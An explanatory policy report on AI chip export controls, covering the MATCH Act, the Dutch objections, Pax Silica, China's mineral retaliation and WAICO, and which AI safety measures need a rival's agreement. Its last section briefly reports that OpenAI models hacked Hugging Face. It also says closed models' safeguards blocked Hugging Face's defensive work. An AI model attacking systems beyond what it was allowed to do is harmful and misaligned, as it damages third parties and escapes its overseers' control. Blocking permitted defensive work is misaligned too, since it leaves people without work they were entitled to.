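Five governments have jurisdiction over almost every difficult step in making advanced AI chips: the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Together they could probably keep most of these chips, and the machines that make them, from a rival for years. Russia isn't one of them, so its veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement matters little for these controls. But several of the five each have a practical veto, because they could ruin a control by allowing sales to continue, and the five disagree about how much to withhold from China. In late 2026 the Netherlands had the most important of these vetoes, and the US Congress was considering a law to override it.

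### Which states hold the chokepoints

A company such as Nvidia designs an AI chip. A factory, usually in Taiwan, prints the circuits onto silicon wafers using Dutch, Japanese and American machines. The processor then goes into a package with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. The shares below are rough estimates for 2025.

| Step | Main suppliers | Share of supply | Where they are based |
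| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines | ASML | 100% | Netherlands |
| Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines | ASML, Nikon | ASML over 90% | Netherlands, Japan |
| Etching, deposition and inspection tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | Most of the market between them | United States, Japan |
| Manufacturing the most advanced processors | TSMC | About 90% | Taiwan |
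| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly 100%, about 80% of it South Korean | South Korea, United States |
| AI chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google | Nvidia about 80% | United States |

No Chinese factory has received one of ASML's EUV machines, because the Dutch government has never allowed it. The current dispute is about the previous generation of machines, immersion DUV. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC used them to make a 7-nanometre processor for a Huawei phone that went on sale in 2023. TSMC had been making chips of that class since 2018. SMIC's method exposes each wafer several times, which is slower and wastes more chips than EUV.

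The suppliers also depend on each other. ASML buys its mirrors from Zeiss in Germany and builds light sources for its machines in San Diego, so the US government could disrupt the Dutch company's monopoly by withholding American parts.

China can get computing power by importing finished chips or by importing the tools to make its own, so suppliers need to control both. The United States can do a lot to control finished chips by itself, since American companies design most of them, but it needs help from the Netherlands and Japan to control the tools.

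### The 2023 understanding

The United States acted alone when it restricted exports of chipmaking tools to China in October 2022, so American toolmakers risked losing sales to the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. In January 2023, officials from the three governments met in Washington and reached an understanding. They never published it, and neither the Dutch nor the Japanese rules that followed named China as the target.

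| Country | In force | What it controlled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | October 2022 | Tools and parts for advanced Chinese factories, and Americans' work there |
| Japan | 23 July 2023 | 23 kinds of equipment, including tools for cleaning, etching and lithography |
| Netherlands | 1 September 2023 | ASML's newer immersion machines and some deposition tools |

The Dutch rules left out two older immersion models still capable of advanced work. From November 2023 the United States claimed authority over sales of those models to advanced Chinese factories because they contained American parts. In September 2024 the Dutch government brought both models under its own licensing rules. This gave Washington the export controls it wanted and returned the decision about these exports to the Dutch government.

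Chinese buyers also had time to stock up. The Netherlands began enforcing its controls nearly six months after announcing them, and in early 2024 China accounted for about half of ASML's machine sales by value. Some of those machines were late deliveries of old orders, so the figure overstates the stockpiling.

The three countries' controls also work differently. American rules restrict sales to particular companies and factories, while the Dutch and Japanese governments mostly require export licenses for listed machines. FDD Action (2026), an American advocacy group, argues that this subjects US toolmakers to tougher rules than their Dutch and Japanese competitors. It adds that China can evade bans on named companies by buying through front companies.

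### How American law reaches a foreign machine

Governments normally control exports from their own territory. Under its foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims authority over some goods made entirely abroad. Two conditions have to hold:

1. Specified American technology or software helped to make the item, or the factory used equipment derived from that technology.
2. The item is going to a country, company or use that the rule covers.

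For example, TSMC made Huawei's chips in Taiwan on production lines that used American equipment, so the chips met the first condition. In 2020 the US Commerce Department extended the rule to chips made for Huawei, which met the second condition. TSMC then needed an American licence to ship them from one foreign country to another, and it stopped supplying Huawei that September.

A separate "de minimis" rule usually brings a foreign product under US export law if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value. The United States cut that threshold to zero for the older Dutch machines.

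In December 2024, the Commerce Department extended the foreign direct product rule to many chipmaking tools and to high-bandwidth memory. It exempted exports from about 30 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, but not South Korea. SK Hynix and Samsung therefore needed American permission to sell this memory to China, while the Dutch government remained the main regulator of ASML's exports.

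American officials can't stop a shipment at a Dutch port, but they can fine the exporter, cut off its supply of American parts and bar it from American customers. Those threats work well against a company like ASML but would have no effect on a Chinese toolmaker that needed no American parts.

Allies have successfully resisted this kind of pressure before. In June 1982 President Reagan extended American controls to European companies supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France told their companies to honour the contracts, and Reagan lifted the controls that November. The United States has a stronger position in chipmaking than it had in pipelines, but heavy use of the rule could still persuade foreign companies to redesign their products without American parts.

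### What the MATCH Act would require

The bill's full name in the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) is the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act. Members of both parties introduced it in the House and Senate on 2 April 2026, and it would work in three stages:

1. The United States would ban exports of DUV lithography machines to anywhere in China and write restrictions on five Chinese chip companies into law.
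2. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls.
3. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would extend the foreign direct product rule to their companies' tools.

Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes the bill as an attempt to take chip-export decisions away from the Commerce Department. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the bill as introduced also covered servicing and some etching machines. It let factories in China under American or allied control keep buying tools, which presumably matters to South Korean memory makers with plants there.

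The 150-day deadline is tight. Japan took 114 days to bring its 2023 controls into force after announcing them, but the Netherlands took 177, even though its government had already decided to act. If President Trump signed the bill on 31 December 2026 and the 150 days began that day, the deadline would fall on 30 May 2027.

Industry lobbying softened the bill within weeks. Its sponsors dropped a country-wide ban on machines that etch at very low temperatures and relaxed the provisions on servicing, but kept the ban on DUV machines. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved this version 36 to 8. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast argued that China cannot make advanced chips without these tools and probably won't be able to for years.

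Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. In July it was expected to go into the Senate's version with two others, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would write limits on chip sales to China into law, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips end up.

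As of 8 December, the MATCH Act's place in the defence bill was still in doubt. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, thought the act was too broad and might be delayed until the following year, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Banks, a Republican, still wanted Congress to pass the chip measures immediately (Prokerala's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026)).

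### Why the Netherlands objects

The Dutch government already restricts ASML's exports and doesn't oppose controls in principle, but it argues that the Netherlands should decide what Dutch companies sell. Trade minister Sjoerdsma and Prime Minister Jetten promised to do everything they could to stop the bill, and Sjoerdsma planned talks in Washington on 9 and 10 December. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, also argued that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

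Dutch members of parliament supported the government, and some wanted European measures to protect companies like ASML, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). They worried about lost sales as well as sovereignty. China provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk.

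Restrictions on servicing are particularly sensitive. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026) notes that the bill would also restrict support for machines already in China. Lithography machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so a servicing ban could reduce the output of existing Chinese factories, while a sales ban only limits new ones. A servicing ban would also make ASML look unreliable to customers who had already paid.

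Japan has at least as much to lose. Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron would all risk losing sales in China, where Tokyo Electron has recently earned around two-fifths of its revenue. American toolmakers also sell a lot there and already face stricter rules. But Congress can weigh their losses against American security, a choice in which Dutch voters have no say.

The Netherlands' bargaining position is weaker than ASML's monopoly suggests. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe's lack of a cohesive semiconductor policy reduces its leverage. ASML could hardly retaliate by cutting off American chipmakers, because they are among its main customers.

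### From Pax Silica to the San Francisco Declaration

The United States has also tried to build a broader coalition through Pax Silica, an initiative the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips. Accounts of its founding membership differ. Elcano names nine countries, including the Netherlands, and lists Taiwan, the EU and Canada among the guests, while the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) counts eleven signatories.

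The original declaration was mainly about securing supplies, not denying them to others. In a copy from the Government of Lithuania, the signatories promise to reduce "excessive dependencies" and bring in private investment.

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| December 2025 | Founding declaration in Washington |
| 26 March 2026 | State Department announces that it intends to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund |
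| 25 June 2026 | European Commission signs the founding declaration for the EU |
| 12 August 2026 | State Department invites bids for a cargo-checking system, starting in Panama, worth up to $50 million |
| 15 November 2026 | Ten governments sign the San Francisco Declaration |

The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the initiative as an opportunity for European business as well as a security measure. The cargo system would speed approved shipments through customs, which could help honest exporters and let inspectors concentrate on riskier cargo.

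The ten signatories in San Francisco were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. They agreed on two categories of assets to protect, according to the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), quoting the State Department's announcement. One is sensitive technology, including software, components and know-how that could give a hostile state a military or economic advantage. The other is infrastructure such as ports, power networks and communications.

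The declaration also proposes five working groups:

- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI in major industries
- cooperation across the AI supply chain
- "safe harbours" and secure industrial hubs
- the security and resilience of AI technology

None of this binds the signatories as a treaty would. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes the agreement as political cooperation that creates no automatic trade bans or tariffs. The signatories support stronger enforcement of national policies that protect sensitive technology, which could include export controls. But press accounts don't mention a common control list, agreed thresholds or a rule against undercutting one another's controls. The security working group would be the natural place to add them.

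The list of signatories is a bigger weakness if the declaration is to be used to control chips, because it omits the Netherlands and Taiwan, which hold the most important steps in lithography and manufacturing. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, expected the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission to sign the following week, according to InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report. It is unclear whether they did. Taiwan's diplomatic status makes it difficult for it to sign, although its government can apply matching controls without signing.

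Signing has not exempted members from American suspicion either. Singapore signed in the same month that the Commerce Department imposed its new licence requirement on advanced chip exports to the country. The 2024 licence exception did spare partners some paperwork.

The $250 million fund is also small. Even if Washington used all of it to compensate ASML, which isn't its purpose, it would cover less than 3% of the $9 billion at risk. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the fund Congress had approved or the State Department had spent. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean recommended announcing specific investments and mineral purchases by the initiative's first anniversary to make it more credible.

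### Does the United States follow its own advice?

American policy on finished chips makes it harder to ask allies for sacrifices. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier controls, then reversed the decision that summer. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much better H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 scores about 15,800 on the performance measure used in US export controls, more than three times the main control threshold.

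ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* noted in 2026 that the US administration had not substantively updated its controls on chips or chipmaking tools since December 2024. A Dutch minister could reasonably ask why ASML should give up its Chinese customers while the US government takes a share of Nvidia's sales to China.

A government could consistently allow some chip sales to China while refusing to sell chipmaking tools. A chip provides a fixed amount of computing power and wears out, and the United States can stop selling the next one, whereas a lithography machine can help make chips for many years. Selling chips may also reduce Chinese companies' demand for domestic ones. But a buyer with enough imported chips gets powerful AI now, which export controls were supposed to prevent, and allies may reasonably suspect that commercial interests decided which sales were allowed.

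The AI Overwatch Act would partly deal with this problem by turning existing restrictions on the most advanced chips into law and setting conditions for selling others. American Compass, a conservative think tank, reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026. If Congress passed the MATCH Act without the Overwatch Act, allies would face a legal deadline while the president could still approve American sales.

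Congress seems to be moving towards stricter rules. Senate Democrats criticised Trump's approach when he met Xi in September (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). By November many Republicans were also promising tighter controls (Talking Points Memo, *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*, 2026). In a survey for the Reagan National Defense Forum, 57% of Americans favoured strictly limiting sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and 36% opposed it.

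Allies may also wonder whether helping the United States guarantees them access to American AI. None of the arrangements described here guarantees it, so a country could give up sales to China and still lose access to American models later. According to an unconfirmed report in June 2026, which deserves little weight, the US government had ordered an end to foreign access to two models from Anthropic, an American AI company.

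### How chips get through

Smuggling is the simplest form of leakage. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced they had broken up a network accused of exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to China and elsewhere. The chips included the H200, which Trump cleared for sale to China the same day.

Chinese companies can also buy advanced chips through foreign subsidiaries. The Commerce Department moved to stop this in early June 2026 by clarifying that selling such chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia requires a licence. A few days later, two senators, one from each party, pointed out that a subsidiary could still design its own chips and order them from a contract manufacturer such as TSMC, according to the Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026).

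In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after one of Sophgo's chips appeared to match a component in a Huawei AI processor. TSMC could see the chip's design but not necessarily who would use it. Because TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, better checks there on who will use them would close much of this gap.

These cases don't show what share of chips gets through, because investigators find only some violations. Stricter enforcement can also make leakage look worse simply by uncovering more of it.

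### Are chips a weak chokepoint?

Some critics think chips are the wrong thing to control. ASML has called the MATCH Act a bad idea, arguing that a blockade would speed up China's own toolmaking. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. Both companies would profit from looser rules, but the fall in Nvidia's share is consistent with Chinese buyers switching to domestic chips, and Chinese toolmakers have made some progress. SMIC was reportedly testing a Chinese-made immersion lithography machine in 2025, and by the end of the year Chinese engineers had reportedly built a prototype EUV machine, though it had not yet produced a working chip.

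ASML needed well over a decade to turn an EUV prototype into a machine that runs reliably in a factory. China may be faster because it can copy some of what ASML learned and hire some of the people who learned it. Existing controls have already given China most of the incentive to build its own EUV machines, which weakens ASML's argument that one more ban would push it to do so.

Another objection is that good AI needs fewer advanced chips than the designers of the controls assumed. The Chinese company DeepSeek impressed many researchers in late 2024 with a model whose final training run used only about 2,000 Nvidia chips and cost less than $6 million. That cost excluded earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia had designed to stay just within the 2022 controls and which the United States banned a year later. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng,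 had said that his company's main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The case is therefore better evidence that the threshold was poorly set than that chips don't matter.

According to InternetUA, Bloomberg Intelligence analysts expect the United States and China to approach parity in AI and think China could lead in developing large language models by 2030 despite the chip controls. They also expect the United States to keep its advantage in the most powerful underlying models. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile, but training the most powerful models takes the most computing power, so an American lead there is roughly what effective chip controls would produce, though it could also reflect American companies' larger budgets.

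How well the chokepoint works therefore depends on what governments want it to do. Chip controls can't keep a large country from building a capable model, because the country can get a few thousand chips from old stock, rented data centres and smugglers. They do much more to limit how many large models it can train at once and how many copies it can run. These limits matter if governments are worried about a rival's armed forces using AI on a large scale, but they offer little protection if a single model in the wrong hands could do the damage.

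## How does the excluded rival respond?

China has responded to chip controls by restricting exports of minerals that other countries need, spending heavily on replacing what it can't buy, and founding an international AI organisation of its own. The mineral restrictions have had the clearest results so far, including the suspension of an American export control. The new organisation has 38 founding members but has barely started work.

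### Retaliation with minerals

China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, which are used in the magnets of electric motors, missiles and hard drives. It also produces nearly all newly refined gallium, which is used in radar and some specialised chips. Since 2023 it has required export licences for a growing number of these materials, often within days of a new foreign restriction. The timing suggests retaliation, though Chinese officials say the controls protect national security.

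| Announced | What had just happened | What China restricted | What China obtained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 | Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking tools | Gallium and germanium, for all buyers | Nothing visible |
| October 2023 | Tighter American chip rules | Graphite for batteries, for all buyers | Nothing visible |
| December 2024 | American limits on memory and more chipmaking tools | Gallium, germanium and antimony, banned for the United States | Nothing visible at the time |
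| April 2025 | Much higher American tariffs | Seven rare earths and magnets made with them, for all buyers | A tariff truce and, later, an end to American limits on chip-design software |
| October 2025 | An American rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | Five more rare earths, and foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths | A one-year suspension of the American rule |

The April 2025 controls worked faster than the earlier ones because almost every car contains these magnets and factories keep small stocks. Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week, Suzuki paused production of a small car in Japan, and several European parts makers stopped production lines. The controls hurt companies in Japan and the European Union even though neither had imposed the tariffs.

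China's gains that summer were smaller than they look. The United States had restricted chip-design software in late May partly because China was slow to license magnets, so when it lifted those limits in July, both sides mostly returned to where they had been. China gained more from the American decision to let Nvidia sell the H20 chip again. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, linked that decision to the talks on magnets, although Nvidia had also lobbied hard for it.

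The October 2025 dispute directly affected export controls. On 29 September the United States extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any business they owned at least half of, which would have made it harder for them to buy through subsidiaries. Ten days later China announced rules modelled on American ones. A foreign product would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value, whereas the usual American threshold for controlled content is 25%. Chinese officials would also decide case by case whether to license rare earths for making the most advanced chips.

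President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. He met President Xi in South Korea on 30 October, and each government agreed to suspend its new rule for a year. The United States therefore traded away a security control, at least temporarily, but kept its restrictions on the best chips and chipmaking tools.

Retaliation also encourages other countries to find substitutes. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, an American rare earth miner, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. But new supplies take a long time to develop, so China's leverage will probably last for years. Japan started diversifying after a dispute with China in 2010, and more than a decade later it still bought around 60% of its rare earths there.

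Dropping the chip controls would not necessarily end the pressure either, since China has used the same power against Japan over Taiwan.

### An ally caught in the middle: Nexperia

Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes simple, cheap chips for cars and appliances. The United States blacklisted Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, in December 2024, so the September 2025 rule on subsidiaries also covered Nexperia.

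The Dutch government intervened the day after the United States announced that rule, using a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to give itself the power to block company decisions. A Dutch court then suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng. The government said it feared that Zhang was moving technology and production out of Europe, and denied acting on American orders. But court documents showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to get an exemption from the blacklist.

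On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which packaged about 70% of the chips the company made in Europe. These chips cost very little, but carmakers couldn't quickly approve replacements. Honda stopped production in Mexico and Volkswagen warned of shortages.

China began granting exemptions after the Trump-Xi meeting, and the White House listed the resumption of Nexperia's exports among the meeting's results. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. The court case continued, as did the dispute over supplies between Nexperia's European and Chinese operations.

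The Netherlands has a monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines, yet China could hurt it through car-chip packaging, a much simpler business. The United States and China then settled part of the dispute between themselves. Allies asked to join a new control may reasonably want to be promised help if China retaliates and a say in any deal that follows.

### Building substitutes

China's third national chip investment fund, set up in 2024, has about $47 billion. The government has also guaranteed customers for Chinese chips. In 2025, regulators discouraged large technology companies from buying some Nvidia chips and reportedly told state-funded data centres to use domestic ones.

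This policy partly conflicts with retaliation. If China persuades the United States to sell it better chips, Chinese chipmakers lose customers. That may explain why Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 within weeks of regaining access to it. A coalition can't assume China would accept restored chip supplies in exchange for agreeing to something else.

Substitution is far from complete. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's finding that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. China's actual share could be somewhat higher if its companies disclose less than others do.

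China has had more success offering substitutes for American models. Participants in a July 2026 discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues said several firms were turning to Chinese models where American ones were less accessible or affordable. They thought China had helped other countries more by publishing models than by making diplomatic promises.

### China's own AI organisation

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2025. That November, Xi promoted it at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that Trump skipped, according to Modern Diplomacy's *China Proposes World AI Organization as U.S. Skips APEC Summit* (2025).

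On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, signed the founding agreement, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. More joined over the following weeks. In November the Chinese state news agency Xinhua counted 38 founding members and reported that China was the first to ratify. Officials were still setting up the organisation, which will be headquartered in Shanghai.

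China has unveiled the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which any state can join. Its Council makes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China. WAICO's priorities are to train people and spread AI technology in developing countries, match countries that need AI systems with suppliers, and support the UN's work on AI. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), by RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, also lists harmonising technical standards as a priority.

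None of this work restricts what members build or sell. The standards may matter most, because a country that builds its public services around Chinese specifications will find it expensive to change suppliers. SESEC considers it an open question whether members will shape the standards or adopt China's.

A Chinese research centre estimated that the first 37 members had nearly half the world's population. Based on national population figures, the share appears to be about 40%, and China accounts for over two-fifths of that.

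### Open bodies and clubs

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, compared 15 AI governance bodies and documents in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*. They scored breadth of membership from 0 to 1 and gave each body a score for its priorities:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A positive score means a body's founding text puts more weight on sovereignty and development than on rights and safety. A body also received one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

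| Body | Who can join | Breadth | Orientation | Machinery (out of 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WAICO (as proposed) | Any state | 1.00 | +2.0 | 1 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | Any state | 1.00 | 0.0 | 3 |
| Global Partnership on AI | States that share its values | 0.50 | −1.0 | 4 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | States that share its values | 0.40 | −1.5 | 4 |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | States that share its values | 0.30 | −1.5 | 3 |

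The study concludes that no established global body combines open membership, no test of values and a focus on development, the gap WAICO is meant to fill. This seems to describe China's offer accurately, but the scores are rough. Subtracting safety from development treats the two as opposites, so a body that stresses both can score the same as one that stresses neither. The study also compares WAICO's early promises with other bodies' negotiated texts.

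Before the July signing, Guey and colleagues predicted that WAICO would attract mainly developing countries, set no political conditions for entry, and share few members with the Global Partnership on AI. All three predictions look correct so far. Of the first 37 members, only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia had also joined the partnership. The predictions were fairly safe, however, since press reports had already described which regions China was inviting.

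The study left out the export control regimes and Pax Silica. The clubs it covered mostly write principles, which outsiders are free to copy, whereas a chip coalition controls something outsiders want to buy.

### The UN's Global Dialogue

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues call it the first international AI forum to include all 193 member states. It covered AI's opportunities, unequal access, safety, and human rights and oversight. The dialogue is for discussion and can't impose rules. The UN has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

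The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. This helps explain the appeal of WAICO, which mainly offers capacity-building.

The United States gave the dialogue little political weight. It sent Katie Strickland, a White House science adviser, who emphasised AI adoption, economic growth and the protection of liberty. In February it had been one of only two countries to vote against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel.

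China seems to have used the UN mainly to add legitimacy to its own projects. During a UN technology summit in Geneva that same week, a Chinese state research institute launched an initiative to pool methods for testing AI models. Nine days after the dialogue ended, UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the WAICO signing in Shanghai.

### Are exclusive groups legitimate?

China argues that AI should benefit everyone and that closed groups divide the world into countries with AI and countries without it. Li warned in 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China made a similar complaint about the Australia Group and the other export control regimes, but the argument is stronger for AI because so many civilian uses depend on the same chips as military ones.

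Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) adds that American licensing could force partners to choose between digital sovereignty and computing power. Its main example is a draft American rule that would have required governments to give security assurances and invest in American AI if their companies wanted more than 200,000 of Nvidia's top chips. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft in March 2026, so it shows only what some officials were considering. But the United Arab Emirates had already accepted similar terms, removing Huawei equipment and promising about $1.4 trillion of investment over a decade.

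Supporters of a coalition reply that an open body can't protect sensitive technology. If any state can join, the members can't agree in confidence on which buyers to refuse, because those buyers may be members too. WAICO's members include Russia and Iran, and many chip suppliers already refuse to sell to them.

The coalition's answer justifies a closed group for licensing chips and sharing intelligence about smugglers, but not excluding countries from talks on testing, accident reports or training, because those talks reveal much less. A demand for investment is also hard to defend as a security measure.

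China's position has a similar weakness. China calls AI a public good, but its October 2025 rules would have given it a say over foreign chips made with tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. WAICO's stated priorities also do not include guaranteed access to Chinese minerals.

### Does competition make later agreement harder?

Several participants in the July discussion feared that Pax Silica and WAICO would together encourage governments to see AI governance as a contest between two blocs. Some also expected the United States and China to split over standards for AI agents. Others dismissed WAICO as mostly for show, saying it had few senior signatories and few African participants. The complaint about Africa is weak, because 10 of the original 29 signatories were African.

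Some states have kept ties to both sides. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in late June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. It had hedged similarly over the Australia Group. Pax Silica members also have reasons to want an alternative. According to Tanner and colleagues, many sought reassurance about access to American models after the US government delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. The episode also makes the June report of an American cut-off more credible than it first seemed.

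China founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank after years of frustration with its small share of votes in the established lenders. Britain, Germany and France joined in 2015 despite American objections, and the bank went on to finance many projects jointly with the World Bank. That December, the US Congress approved a long-delayed reform giving China more votes in the International Monetary Fund, although it is hard to tell how much the new bank contributed to that decision. Rival institutions can therefore coexist and even cooperate, but sharing control of a sensitive technology with a rival is much harder than sharing a loan.

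Competition probably gives smaller states room to bargain. A government that dislikes American inspections of its data centres can ask what China would offer instead, which gives each supplier a reason to relax its terms. More countries may get access to AI as a result, but a coalition would find it harder to insist on safeguards against resale.

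## Which AI safety limits need the rival's agreement?

Governments can adopt most AI safety measures without their rival's agreement. The main exception is a limit on how large or capable a model anyone may train, because a leading developer that doesn't take part can build the system the others have agreed not to build. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents, but neither announced a limit on its own development.

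### Three groups of measures

Barrett's model gives a rough way to sort safety measures. In it, a country that cooperates gives up *c* and adds *d* to every country's payoff, including its own. If *d* is larger than *c*, the country gains by acting alone. If *d* is smaller, several countries may still gain by acting together, as long as outsiders can't cancel the benefit. For some measures, though, *d* stays close to zero until the last leading developer joins.

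| Who has to take part | Measures | If a leading developer stays out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One state | Protecting model weights, testing models at home | The state still protects its own models and learns what they can do |
| A coalition | Shared evaluations, incident reporting, conditions on market access | Members still get better tests and earlier warnings, but learn little about the outsider's unreleased models |
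| Every leading developer | Limits on training or on the capability of models | The outsider can build what the members gave up |

There is no sharp line between limits that need the rival's agreement and limits that don't. Testing a model is cheap, but withholding it because of the results can make a company lose its lead. A government may hesitate to require withholding while the rival's companies face no such rule.

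### What a state gains from alone

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of the training without paying for the chips. Protecting the weights therefore benefits a country whatever its rival does. For the United States, it also supports the chip controls, since theft would give China a model it might have lacked the computing power to train. Good security is expensive and slows researchers down, and a company bears only part of the harm a theft does to the country, so governments have a reason to require more security than companies would choose.

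Domestic testing is also useful without the rival's agreement, because a government wants to know before release whether a model can help someone attack its power grid. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's testing body, has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order under which developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before release. As Tanner and colleagues point out, the order doesn't specify what officials should test for, and it rules out compulsory licensing.

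None of this needed China's consent. But domestic testing covers only the models that developers hand over. If a Chinese company publishes a model with a dangerous ability, Americans can download it regardless of what the US government has tested.

### What a coalition can sustain

The best example of shared evaluation is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a network of government testing bodies that began work in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten initial members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, according to NIST's fact sheet on the network (2024). In December 2025 the members dropped the word "safety" and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

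The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint test, which examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and how often it made claims that a supplied text didn't support. The main lesson was that small differences in method, or in how testers had optimised the model to run, could change the results. Later rounds covered ten languages and then AI agents, including whether they leaked data or helped with fraud.

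That lesson applies to any future limit on AI capability. If two governments test the same model and get different scores, they will argue about whether its developer exceeded the limit, so they need to agree on a common testing method before they agree on a treaty.

The network can survive without China because it requires little of its members and gives them something useful straight away. Its mission statement commits them to share research and work towards common testing practices. The network has no power over developers, so nobody has to withhold a model that does badly in tests. The more than $11 million in research funding announced at its launch was for work on AI-generated images, audio and text, not on the most dangerous abilities.

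Members can test many Chinese models despite China's absence, because leading Chinese companies publish them. The American institute released an evaluation of several DeepSeek models in September 2025 without needing permission. But members can't test a Chinese model before its release or see how its developer trained it. China set up a counterpart to the foreign institutes in early 2025 and is developing its own testing methods. If the two sides' methods diverge, they will have no agreed measure on which to base a limit.

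Incident reporting works in a similar way. People in many countries use the same few models, so a warning from one government helps the others even if China reports nothing. One AI incident can also involve several companies. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that safeguards in closed American models had blocked his team from using them for defence, so the team used an openly published Chinese model. A coalition's warnings would be more useful if they reached companies like Hugging Face quickly, wherever their software came from.

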